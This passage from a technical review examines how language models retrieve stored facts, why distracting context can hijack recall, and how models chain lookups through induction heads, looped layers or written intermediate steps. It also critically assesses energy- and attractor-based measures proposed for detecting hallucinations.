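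They tested it on 21,919 prompts, each with a true and a false answer, using GPT-2, two versions of Google's Gemma and LLaMA-2-7B. In one test, they started the prompt with "Do not think of Guam", where Guam was the false answer. In another, they added true sentences stating that the false answer was wrong. Both changes made the models give the false answer a higher probability than the true one more often, and repeating the added sentence strengthened the effect.

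The example memory with three landmarks behaves similarly. If attention adds the Colosseum's vector to the Eiffel Tower's, the output is the sum of their separate outputs, $(1.92,1.6)$, and Paris still scores higher than Rome. If it adds the Colosseum's vector twice, Rome scores higher, at 2.6 to 2.24. A linear memory adds up its cues, so the word "not" can't cancel a mention unless an earlier layer has used it to change the vectors.

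Jiang and colleagues developed this idea in a one-layer transformer trained to predict a missing token from related ones, much as "France" and "capital" suggest Paris. Attention combined information from the related tokens, and the value matrix worked as an associative memory. Replacing the trained value matrix with a hand-built sum of outer products hardly reduced accuracy. But their task ignores word order, so a model trained on it couldn't learn how "not" changes a sentence. Their work shows how hijacking could arise from associative recall, but doesn't establish that this is the cause in GPT-2.

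A simpler explanation is that models tend to repeat words from the prompt. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 XL and four Llama models gave a higher probability to any token that had appeared earlier, even a random one such as "Promotion". The probability often rose by a factor of 10 to 100, though usually from a very low level. This effect, which they call contextual entrainment, could explain much of the effect of mentioning Chicago without any retrieval from the weights. It is a weaker explanation for Jiang and colleagues' finding that a related word can be enough, such as "France" when the false answer is "French", so that finding is their best evidence for a memory that responds to associations.

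Niu and colleagues also identified the 3–10% of attention heads responsible for the hijacking. When they switched these heads off, the model answered much as it would have without the distracting text. This suggests that the correct association was still in the weights and that hijacking added a competing answer instead of blocking retrieval.

### Whether recent models still do it

Later models can still be distracted in this way, though most of the evidence comes from small and medium-sized ones. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". In about three quarters of the test prompts, the first sentence clearly reduced the model's preference for the right answer over the distracting one. In those cases, the odds in favor of the right answer fell by a factor of nearly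 50 on average. Zheng and Shi did not measure how often the answer changed. Many of the same heads were involved in very different relations, so a general copying mechanism probably plays a large part.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, did count how often misleading context changed a model's answer. They gave six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters multiple-choice questions and kept only those a model answered correctly without any context. Adding a true statement about a different person, place or year led the models to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases, and adding a false statement about the right one did so in 75.4%. When a passage with the correct answer was also included, these figures fell to 0.9% and 21.0%. The models often failed to notice that a true statement didn't apply to the question. When they did notice this in a separate test, they still chose the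 wrong answer 20.3% of the time.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found that larger models were less likely to repeat a sentence from the prompt, but that the sentence had more influence on other possible responses. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept a model is told to suppress remains detectable in its internal states, though less clearly than one the prompt only mentions. Even unrelated prose can change how much a model relies on what it has memorized, according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026).

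*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related but much stronger test on frontier models. Its prompts contain several worked examples of a false scientific rule, with hints that the rule is only someone's personal theory, followed by a question about reality. Among answers that fit either the real rule or the false one, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the real rule 55% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash only 14%. Consistent examples are also a normal way to show a model what the user wants, so the models may have misread the task rather than failed to recall the real rule. None of these studies repeats the Eiffel Tower prompts on a frontier model, and a model that resists a single stray mention could still fail the harder test.

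Hijacking also doesn't reliably show that a model recalled its answer. Entrainment raises the probability of a mentioned token at the output, however the model produced the competing answer, so mentioning Sacramento could weaken "Austin" even in a model that worked it out through Texas.

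## How lookups are chained into reasoning

To get from "Dallas" to "Austin", a model has to look up which state Dallas is in, then look up that state's capital. Each step can be an ordinary retrieval. The hard part is connecting them, because the output of one lookup has to work as the cue for the next.

### Induction heads

One such chain, which researchers understand particularly well, copies Mara's locker number from earlier in the prompt. They call the head that does the copying an induction head. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) explains how it works with an attention head in an earlier layer.

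The prompt was "Mara's locker is number 417. On Tuesday Mara opened locker number". The early head attends from every token to the one before it and adds a copy of that earlier token to the residual stream. The vector at "417" then contains the information that "number" came just before. The induction head uses the last token, "number", as its query. This query matches the key at "417", which contains "preceded by 'number'", and the head raises the probability of "417".

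A single attention layer can't search this way. Before any attention, the vector at "417" holds only the token and its position, so its key can't contain information about what came before it. The early head has to supply that information.

The copy also has to differ from the original token, or the query "number" would match the earlier "number" instead of "417". In a simplified model that Bietti and colleagues analyze, the early head multiplies the token's vector by a random matrix. This makes the copy nearly perpendicular to the original, so it works as a separate label.

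The whole mechanism fits into three memories of the outer-product kind that can also store facts:

$$\sum_t p_t\,p_{t-1}^{\top}\qquad\quad \sum_a e_a\,\tilde e_a^{\top}\qquad\quad \sum_a u_a\,\hat e_a^{\top}$$

Here $p_t$ is the vector for position $t$, $e_a$ is the vector for token $a$, and $\tilde e_a$ is the label that the early head makes from it. The position memory, on the left, makes the early head attend to the previous token. The matching memory, in the middle, connects a token in the query with its label in a key. The output memory, on the right, converts the value $\hat e_a$ that the induction head retrieves into a higher score for token $a$, using that token's output vector $u_a$.

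Bietti and colleagues tested transformers on sequences of characters with the statistics of Shakespeare's plays. Within a sequence, each trigger character was always followed by one particular character, chosen at random. The pairings changed from sequence to sequence, so the weights couldn't store them. From a trigger's second appearance on, a two-layer transformer predicted the next character with more than 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

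### Training builds the chain backwards

Bietti and colleagues also tracked how training fills the three memories. They measured the share of intended associations that each memory returned correctly, and froze some of the memories for part of training.

The memories formed in the reverse of the order the model uses them. The output memory came first, and without it the other two learned nothing. It can learn while attention is spread evenly over the text, because the right character is always somewhere in the text and so makes up a small part of the average. Once the output memory works, attending to the right position reduces the prediction error, so training can improve the search. Bietti and colleagues prove for a simplified setting that one gradient step on each memory, in this order, is enough.

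This suggests that in longer chains, too, training does little to make a model produce an intermediate result until later parts of the model can use it.

The models learned common character pairs, which they could store in their weights, faster than they learned to copy from the context. When a stored pair conflicted with the context, the models often followed the induction head, which copies from the context. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2024) analyzes this balance between context and stored pairs in more detail.

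### Why two stored facts don't connect by themselves

An induction head searches the prompt, but answering the question about Dallas requires two facts stored in the weights. A model can store both facts and still be unable to chain them.

A small linear memory shows why. Leave out the relations and suppose that the memory stores only "Dallas → Texas" and "Texas → Austin". As cues, Dallas is $(1,0)$ and Texas is $(0,1)$. As an answer, Austin is $(-1,0)$. The vector for Texas as an answer is still open, and the two matrices below come from two choices for it:

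$$\text{Texas}=(1,0):\;\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad \text{Texas}=(0,1):\;\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices return the correct answer to each single question. But if the answer vector for Texas is $(1,0)$, it is identical to the cue vector for Dallas, so feeding it back into the memory returns Texas again. If it is $(0,1)$, it matches the cue vector for Texas, and the second lookup returns Austin. Training on single facts never compares the answer vector for Texas with the cue vector for Texas, so it does not favor the matrix that can be chained.

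A transformer also has to store the facts in the right order across its layers. If its middle layers produce Texas but only its early layers can look up the capital of Texas, Texas comes too late for that lookup. The model would need another copy of the capital fact in a later layer.

### Facts that a model has seen only on their own

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues with made-up facts shows where chained lookups fail. Their eight-layer transformer learned 20 facts about each of 2,000 entities, 40,000 in all. It was also trained on 273,600 two-fact combinations built from 95% of those facts, here called the practiced facts. The remaining 5%, the isolated facts, appeared only alone.

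The model learned to combine practiced facts but failed whenever the second fact was isolated. When only the first fact was isolated, the model initially failed but learned to answer those questions later in training.

To find the bridge entity, Zhang and colleagues translated the vectors at each layer into probabilities for output tokens. A real-world equivalent of their questions would be "Dallas, state, capital". In this example's terms, they found that the vector at "state" pointed clearly to Texas, the bridge entity, by layer 5. In later layers, the probability of Austin rose at "capital".

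They then tested whether the model had one representation of Texas or many. They replaced the layer-5 vector in the Dallas question with one from a different single fact with the same answer, such as "Houston, state". If the model still answered "Austin", the two versions of Texas were interchangeable. They also replaced the vector at "capital" with one from a question with a different answer, so that the model couldn't read Austin directly from there.

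Early in training, this replacement usually failed because the model's vector for Texas was specific to the question, although the model could already answer the combinations it had trained on. Replacements taken from practiced facts began to work when the model began to answer new combinations of those facts. Replacements taken from isolated facts began to work later, when the model began to answer questions that started with an isolated fact. Putting random noise in the same place reduced accuracy, which shows that the model was using the vector.

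So the model could produce a good representation of the bridge entity even from an isolated fact. Zhang and colleagues locate the remaining failure in the upper layers. For the single question "Texas, capital", the lower layers already find Austin, and the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. In the Dallas question, the upper layers have to look up the capital themselves. If they were never trained to do this with a particular fact, they may not contain it in a usable form.

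As a check, they fitted a linear map from the layer-5 vector at the last position to the final vector there. The map predicted the final vector almost perfectly for single facts but did clearly worse for two-fact questions, as one would expect if the upper layers still had to bring in information from another position. This shows that the upper layers do different work in the two cases, but not that this difference causes the failure. A further experiment gives better evidence that it does. They continued training only the upper layers on the isolated facts, presenting the entity and relation as internal vectors instead of tokens. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, although this extra training contained no two-fact questions.

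Pretrained language models show a similar pattern. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned invented facts through additional training. Without writing out intermediate steps, they failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. The real facts had probably appeared in many combinations during pretraining, while the invented ones were isolated.

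### Using the same layers twice

If a fact is stored in the lower layers but not in the upper ones, the model could run the lower layers again. Zhang and colleagues built a looped model whose top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so the vectors from the first pass go through the same layers a second time.

| Fact for the first step | Fact for the second step | Standard model | Looped model |
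|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practiced | Learns late in training | 97% |
| Practiced | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

The last two figures for the looped model fell to 83% and 54% with a Llama-style design. With the original design and real facts in natural language, they were 79% and 66%.

The loop also made the bridge entity's vector more like that of an ordinary input. Zhang and colleagues compared the entity's vector at layer 5 with its vector at layer 1 when it appears as a token. The cosine similarity was about zero in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one. In the small memory above, this corresponds to making the vector for Texas as an answer similar to the vector for Texas as a cue.

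Looping doesn't always produce this match. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on single facts about two separate sets of 500 made-up entities, but on two-fact sentences about only one set. The test questions required combining facts about the other set, whose entities had never served as a bridge between two facts in training. A plain looped model answered at most 1.2% of these questions correctly, no better than a standard transformer.

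Two differences from the earlier experiment may explain this. Zhang and colleagues gave their model 7.2 combinations for every practiced fact, while Zhang and Chen used two or four. And when Zhang and colleagues isolated a fact about an entity, most of that entity's other facts were still practiced.

Zhang and Chen then designed Baton, a looped model that hands over the bridge entity in a fixed form. After the first pass, it converts its prediction for the bridge back into an ordinary token vector, which the second pass can read as if the entity had been in the prompt. To test whether the form mattered, they changed one version of Baton to hand over the internal vector unconverted.

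| Model | What the second pass receives | Best accuracy on the new set |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | Internal vectors | At most 1.2% |
| Baton | Token vector of the predicted bridge | 98–100% |
| Baton without conversion | Internal vector of the predicted bridge | 2–3% |

The model without conversion still predicted the right bridge entity in at least 99.9% of the questions, but the next lookup couldn't use that intermediate result.

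These figures come from models trained to predict only the answer in each sentence. Baton did worse when trained to predict every token, as language models are. Its accuracy on the new set peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%. During the decline, it still recalled the single facts and usually found the right bridge. When Zhang and Chen inserted the correct bridge by hand, accuracy rose by at most 18 percentage points, so most of the loss was in the second lookup.

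The training targets before the answer seem to damage the second lookup. After "Dallas's state's", for example, the next word could be "capital", "governor" or any other relation, and a language model has to spread its probability over them. When Zhang and Chen removed these targets from the two-fact sentences in one version of the experiment, accuracy stayed at 99–100%. They don't know how the damage happens, or whether it also happens in large language models.

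### A new answer without an intermediate step

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tried a simpler way to match answers and cues. They trained models only on single facts and one extra task, called an identity bridge, in which the model repeats the bridge entity (given "Texas", it outputs "Texas"). A GPT-2 model trained without this task failed on every unseen combination, while several kinds of transformer trained with it reached almost perfect accuracy on the simplest version of the problem.

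This looks like composition, but at least some of it is a shortcut. Lin and colleagues got the same result from a model too simple to take two steps. It adds up the vectors of the tokens in the question and multiplies the sum by one matrix. The score for an answer is therefore a sum of separate contributions:

$$\text{score}(\text{Austin})=A_{\text{Dallas, Austin}}+A_{\text{state, Austin}}+A_{\text{capital, Austin}}$$

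Here $A_{x,y}$ is the amount that token $x$ adds to the score of answer $y$. In the simplest version of the task, every question uses the same two relations, so only the contribution from "Dallas" can favor Austin over another capital. The model must have formed a direct association between Dallas and Austin, although no training example contained both.

The association arises because gradient descent tends to find matrices with a simple shared structure. Training links Dallas to Texas, and Texas to both itself and Austin. The simplest matrix that fits these links gives Dallas a row of scores similar to the row for Texas, so Dallas also becomes linked to Austin. Without the repetition task, the row for Texas doesn't single out Texas, and nothing makes the two rows similar. Lin and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the simple model succeeds with the repetition task and fails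 without it.

The shortcut becomes less reliable when each subject has several possible two-step answers. Lin and colleagues increased the number of first relations from one to nine, and accuracy fell steadily in the simple model and in standard transformers. Stronger regularization, through weight decay or smaller starting weights, restored much of the lost accuracy. It also made the vector for "the state of Dallas" more similar to the vector for Texas, so these models may have learned something closer to two real steps.

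Pretrained models also show signs of the shortcut. Lin and colleagues trained several on additional single facts, then gave them prompts that left out the bridge, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". If a model had learned to answer the full question about the author's birthplace, the author's city had usually also become a more likely continuation of this meaningless prompt.

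In the experiments with the identity bridge, a direct association between subject and answer formed even though the two never occurred together in training. Yang and colleagues filtered their questions to exclude memorized pairs of subject and answer, which can rule out a memorized sentence but not this kind of association.

### Unwritten steps in larger models

In the birth-year puzzle from *Physics of Language Models*, a model might have to find who was born in the same year as Bob, then look up that person's birth year. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did noticeably better than guessing. They got about 50% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the statements.

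The same models scored 99% or more when the prompt stated the person's birth year directly, so they could do each lookup in a short text but failed to connect the lookups.

Current frontier models are far better at this. In September 2026, Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts that required several steps, and instructed both models to answer immediately. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens for any of the 540 answers each model gave. In one group of prompts, the last three steps were the same: find the inventor an airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The prompts differed in how many steps came before these.

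| Start of the chain | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last capital city downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each row is based on 20 or 50 answers, so the difference between 70% and 62% could be chance. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle chains of about four or five steps with somewhat obscure facts, and Sol two or three. The test was informal, with handpicked questions and no interventions. Astra may have skipped some steps, although Subramani thinks this is unlikely for most prompts.

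Broader tests also show a jump. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff gave 14 models questions from 43 benchmarks and prevented them from writing a chain of thought, the intermediate steps models usually write before an answer. GPT-5.5 could solve half of the problems that take people about three minutes. This time had doubled roughly once a year since 2019, and the trend pointed to about seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's time on the same tasks is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. Its gains were especially clear on tasks that require steps in sequence, including chains of lookups.

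Looping may be part of the reason. The newsletter Latent Space called Astra "lightly looped" when it came out, while Raschka, in an article on looped transformers, treated its architecture as rumor. Subramani suggests that a loop would give the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. This fits the experiments with made-up facts, but nobody has shown that it explains Astra's results. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to recurrence.

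### Writing the steps down

A model can avoid the difficulty of connecting stored facts by writing out the intermediate result. Suppose it writes "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is". The word "Texas" is now in the context, so it enters the bottom layer as an ordinary token vector, the form in which the model learned facts about Texas. The model then has only one fact left to look up, the capital, and can use every layer again to do it.

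Baton does something similar inside the model when it converts the bridge back into a token vector. Writing the bridge out also keeps it in the context memory, so attention can return to "Texas" many steps later. The text then works as external memory, and a long calculation doesn't need to keep all its intermediate results in one vector.

The same approach would split the birth-year puzzle into two easy questions: who was born in the same year as Bob, and when was that person born? *Physics of Language Models* also cites earlier experiments in which models could retrieve facts from their weights but struggled to compare or classify those facts without writing them down first.

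A model can combine internal steps with written ones. If it can take two steps internally for every step it writes, it could, in principle, reason twice as deeply as a model that takes only one, with the same number of written steps.

Writing out an intermediate step loses information, because a word holds less than the vector that produced it. If the model gives Texas a probability of 60% and Oklahoma 40%, it can use both internally, but once it writes "Oklahoma", the next lookup will probably return Oklahoma City. A correct written step also doesn't prove that the answer depends on it. A model that had memorized "Austin" could write "Texas" first without using it. A researcher can test this by replacing "Texas" with "California" and seeing whether the answer changes.

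### When a chain of lookups counts as composition

These chains can count as composition even if every step is a lookup. Composition requires an intermediate result that causally determines the answer, as in the working standard given at the start, and that the model can also reuse.

Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate result, Texas, with California to test whether it determines the answer. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a representation of Texas from another context, which tests whether the result is reusable. A model that associates Dallas directly with Austin would pass the second test because it doesn't use the state, but it would still answer "Austin" after the switch to California.

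The same intermediate result should also work with other questions. If the model's representation of Texas leads to Austin in a question about the capital, it should lead to the right governor in a question about the governor. Otherwise, the model could have learned a vector that stands for "the state in the Dallas capital question" and is useless for anything else.

An induction head meets the causal part of this standard in a very simple form. Changing the label at "417" from "number" to "page" should stop the head from finding that position when it looks up "number". This label is the intermediate result, and it only records the preceding token. The answer is already in the prompt. The Dallas question has the same structure, but its intermediate result is a fact the model has to supply from its weights.

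## Energy and attractor measures tested on language models

If the energy or margin of a lookup differed between recall and reasoning, researchers could measure it in a single run of the model, without replacing Texas with California. Several groups have tried to derive such a measurement from the memory model, mostly to detect false answers. They use "energy" for very different quantities. Some compute it from attention scores, as in the Hopfield energy, and others from hidden states (the vectors in the residual stream) or output probabilities.

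### Hopfield energy and true answers

*Energy Landscapes of Truthfulness in LLM Attention*, a 2026 workshop paper, calculates a Hopfield-style energy from the pre-softmax match scores of attention heads. The energy includes the negative log-sum-exp of these scores, so a strong match between the query and a key lowers the energy.

The study used 300 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, with one true and one false reference answer to each. It measured the energy while Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, processed both answers rather than generating its own.

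True answers had lower energy on average, with a paired effect size of −0.27, meaning the average difference within a pair was 0.27 times the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, the true answer has the lower energy in about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Retrieval margins were larger for true answers, with a similar effect size of 0.24. With 300 pairs, these effects are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small.

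The study also trained a simple classifier on 15 energy-based features, and it reached an AUC of 0.66. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The target was whether answers were true, not whether they came from recall or reasoning. The abstract reports no prediction made in advance and no comparison with answer likelihood, length or attention entropy. Length alone could produce such a result. If $n$ keys all have the same score $s$, their log-sum-exp is $s+\ln n$, so doubling the number of keys lowers the energy by 0.69 even though no key matches any better. Later words attend to more keys, so longer answers tend to have lower average energy.

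Wording is another possible explanation. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, found that a word-frequency classifier given only the answers reached an AUC of 0.84 on HaluBench, a different benchmark. They filtered the benchmark before testing their own detectors. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) found that part of the truth signal inside models comes from the answer and hardly depends on the question. In the TruthfulQA study, the energy difference appeared mainly in layers 0–8. The paper attributes this to associative pattern matching, but early layers could also be responding to phrasing.

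An energy measure is useful only if it adds information beyond simpler measures, including likelihood and entropy. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that more probable answers were more often correct within most datasets, though the strength of the relationship varied and it reversed in one dataset. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) predicted in advance that higher attention entropy would mean a higher chance of error.

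Volodichev and colleagues trained detectors to judge whether a given text supported an answer. Adding attention features to hidden states and output scores significantly improved detection in 6 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and never significantly worsened it.

### What low attention energy can mean

Dotlačil and Takmaz (2026), in *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty*, split the log-sum-exp of a head's scaled scores $s_i$ into two parts:

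$$\log\sum_i e^{s_i}=\sum_i w_is_i+H(w)$$

The first part is the average score, weighted by the attention weights $w_i$, and the second is the attention entropy. The energy is minus this sum, so either strong matches or diffuse attention can lower it. For example, a head that looks up a single key with a score of 5, while all other keys score far lower, has an energy of about −5. A head that averages evenly over 148 keys that all score 0 has nearly the same energy, because $\ln148$ is about 5.

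Energy can also change without affecting the model. Adding 3 to every score lowers the energy by 3 but leaves the attention weights and the head's output unchanged. Such a shift occurs when a query matches a component that all the keys share. The margin between the two highest scores doesn't change, because the added constant cancels.

Attention sinks distort energy as well. If the sink scores 8 and the log-sum-exp of all other tokens is 5, the log-sum-exp of all tokens together is 8.05. Raising the 5 to 6 increases the total only to 8.13, so the energy mostly measures how well the query matches the sink. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a hallucination detector on sink scores alone. A detector based on total energy might be using the same signal, even if its designers attribute its results to memory retrieval.

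Even in an ideal memory, low energy doesn't imply accurate recall. In the earlier three-pattern example, a blend of patterns had lower energy than an accurately retrieved pattern. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) compares such blends to hallucinations, because they can look meaningful without matching any stored fact.

Low energy doesn't guarantee that an answer is true or show that the model recalled it. A widely repeated misconception might have low energy, since a model could have learned it as well as any fact. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that misleading correlations in training data cause confident false answers that escape detection. A correct inference could also have low energy, if earlier layers produce a key that closely matches the query.

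Energy has worked better as a predictor of reading difficulty. Dotlačil and Takmaz used NRGPT, a language model that applies one block six times and treats each application as a step down an energy function. People read "called" more slowly in "the firemen that the residents called" than in "the firemen that called the residents". NRGPT's energy after five steps was higher in the first phrase. Attention entropy also showed the difference, but surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is, did not. Across three sets of reading times, energy improved predictions beyond both surprisal and attention entropy.

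This is a stronger test because the expected direction of the effect came from human data and the study included good baselines. But the effect in the firemen sentences disappeared after the sixth step, and the target was reading difficulty. NRGPT's energy also includes a term for its feedforward layer, so it isn't the energy of attention alone.

### The spin-model test on GPT-2

Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, use a different energy measure, borrowed from physics. They treat tokens as interacting magnets, or spins, and define the energy of two tokens as the negative of their match score. To test this, they gave GPT-2 twenty factual prompts, each with a right and a wrong next word.

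For each of GPT-2's 144 heads, they used the token embeddings to calculate how much the head's output favored the right word over the wrong one. They compared this quantity, rather than the pairwise energy, with the model's preference. The calculation uses the value and output matrices, and it makes sense without any analogy to magnets.

The physical picture suggests that a head's calculated preference should match the model's. The strongest correlation between the two was about −0.70, for a head in layer 3 that Bhattacharjee and Lee call antagonistic because its preference tended to be the opposite of the model's. But this was the most extreme of 144 correlations, each based on 20 prompts. If the heads were independent and none was related to the output, at least one correlation this strong would still appear about 10% of the time.

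They then switched heads off for the prompt "Lions are carnivores. Cows are", on which GPT-2 scored the wrong answer, "omnivores", 0.85 higher than "herbivores". Removing an antagonistic head should have narrowed this gap, but it widened slightly, to 0.88. Removing a control head, chosen for its low correlation, widened it to 1.72. The abstract says that the interventions confirmed a causal link, but these numbers don't support that. The test also included no reasoning questions for comparison and no baseline such as attention entropy.

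### Hallucination as a basin in hidden states

In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) measure the distance between hidden states instead of an attention energy. They define a default state for each layer by averaging the model's hidden states on uninformative prompts such as "The" or "Hello". They propose that the region around each default state is a basin of attraction, and that when a model hallucinates, its hidden states drift toward such a default state and lose information about the question.

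Their stated hypothesis was that hallucinations would be easy to separate from correct answers for factual questions, but harder for summaries and common misconceptions. They measured this by the distance of each hidden state from a central point, using the layer that gave the highest AUC:

| Model | Factual questions (HaluEval) | Multi-step questions (MuSiQue) | Summaries (HaluEval) | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
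|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | – | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | – | – | 0.94 |

The four small models fit the hypothesis, but the two larger ones show the opposite pattern. The paper's discussion describes TruthfulQA results as near random in all models, which its table contradicts. One of its theorems also seems to predict the wrong trend. The theorem's lower bound on the spread of correct states relative to hallucinated ones grows with the number of valid answers, yet the measured ratio was highest for questions with a single answer.

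The perfect scores on MuSiQue are suspicious because the best layer was layer 1 in one model and layer 3 in the other two. MuSiQue questions require several facts, and a model is unlikely to have combined them that early. The detector may have picked up a difference in how the true and false answers were written. The main results compare two distance measures with each other, but not with likelihood, length or attention entropy.

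Cherukuri and Varshney also moved hidden states of correct answers toward the average hallucinated state. A classifier trained to tell correct from hallucinated states then gave them a higher probability of hallucination. But moving a point toward a group's average usually makes a classifier more likely to assign it to that group, whether or not the group is an attractor. A direct test would be to displace a hidden state slightly and check whether later layers bring it back.

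*HalluSAE* (2026) uses a related measure it calls potential energy. It splits hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each state with a few active features. The energy is the squared distance between a state's features and a "truth attractor" in the same feature space. Hallucinations and factual answers differed little in energy in early layers and most in late ones. The Hopfield-style energy in the TruthfulQA study showed the opposite pattern, so results for one energy measure may not hold for another.

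Attractors are easier to test for in models that apply the same weights repeatedly. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) measures them directly in such models and explains some failures as states entering unstable or wrong basins. An ordinary transformer uses different weights at each layer, so two nearby hidden states may end up close together without an attractor.

### Energies of output probabilities

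Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, look only at the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Let $z_i(x_i)$ be the score of the token chosen at step $i$, and $z_{i+1}(k)$ the score of each possible token $k$ at the next step. Their measure is

$$\Delta E=z_i(x_i)-\log\sum_k e^{z_{i+1}(k)}$$

They interpret both terms as energies of the same text, so they expect the difference, $\Delta E$, to be zero and treat a discrepancy as a sign of error. But the softmax doesn't require the two terms to be equal. Adding 2 to every score at the next step lowers $\Delta E$ by 2 without changing any probability, so two models with identical output probabilities could have different spilled energies.

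The measure still works on many benchmarks, averaging an AUC of 0.73 across nine benchmarks and four models, compared with 0.56 for the chosen token's raw score. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached 0.87 on trivia questions but only 0.55 on Winogrande, a test of pronoun resolution, and 0.48 on film-review sentiment. Good results depended on isolating the exact answer, because punctuation and the first words of sentences caused false alarms.

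A related measure, which uses only the log-sum-exp, reversed direction between tasks. One version had an AUC of 0.98 on a set of multi-step questions but 0.14 on film reviews, where it ranked wrong answers above right ones most of the time.

Minut and colleagues compared their measures with raw scores, trained classifiers and asking the model whether its answer was true. Their main comparison leaves out the obvious baseline, the answer's normalized log-probability. They aimed to detect errors of any kind, in reasoning as well as in facts, so success on both doesn't help tell the two apart. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also derives an energy from output scores and uses it to estimate uncertainty.

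In *Reasoning as Attractor Dynamics*, Awadhiya proposes that correct chains of reasoning lie in wide basins of a model's output distribution. The method samples several solutions, uses the spectral entropy of each as its energy $E$, and weights each solution in proportion to $e^{-\beta E}$. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, this raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 from 84.7% to 90.1%, removing about a third of its errors.

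This may be a useful way to choose an answer, but it doesn't show that the solutions are attractors. A majority vote among several samples can also improve accuracy without computing an energy, so a vote over the same samples would be the natural baseline. The target was again correctness, and a model can reach a correct answer by recall or by calculation.

### The missing comparison of recall and reasoning

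As of December 2026, no published study seems to test Hopfield energy, separation or the size of metastable states on matched recall and reasoning questions. Liu (2026), in *The Spectral Geometry of Thought*, comes closest, but measures how evenly hidden states vary across different directions. Liu compared 13 reasoning tasks with 6 recall tasks in 11 models. Variation was significantly more spread out during reasoning in seven models and significantly more concentrated in two, though the abstract gives the first number as nine.

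The recall tasks included naming capital cities and the reasoning tasks included tracing computer programs, so they also differed in much more than whether they required recall or reasoning. Text length matters because, for short texts, the calculation uses as many values as there are tokens. In the three base Qwen models, the difference between recall and reasoning tasks reversed when Liu analyzed only the text that the models generated. *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) used attention patterns to separate valid from invalid proofs with 85–96% accuracy, but a model could have memorized a valid proof.

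Studies of human reading offer a better experimental design. *When Context Misleads* by Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), which shares its title with the paper by Li and colleagues, measured energy, surprisal and attention entropy in Dutch stories. Each story had several versions that differed by only a few words, such as whether a character had previously eaten an apple or a pear. The study was about coherence, but recall and reasoning could be compared using texts matched just as closely.

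For example, researchers could train two copies of a small model on made-up facts about two groups of towns. Both copies would learn each town's state and each state's capital. The first copy would also be trained on two-step questions, which ask for the capital of a town's state, with their answers for one group of towns. The second copy would get the same training for the other group. Only one copy could then have memorized the answer to any given two-step question, while the wording and the correct answer would be the same for both. Researchers would still need interventions to confirm how each copy reached its answers, since a model might compute an answer that it had also seen in training.

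The researchers could then compare energy, margins and $k$ on correctly answered questions, leaving out attention sinks. They should choose the heads and the expected direction of any difference in advance. Memory theory doesn't predict that direction, so they would need a pilot experiment to find it. They should then check whether these measures do better than answer probability and attention entropy on new towns.

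## Other ways to separate recall from reasoning

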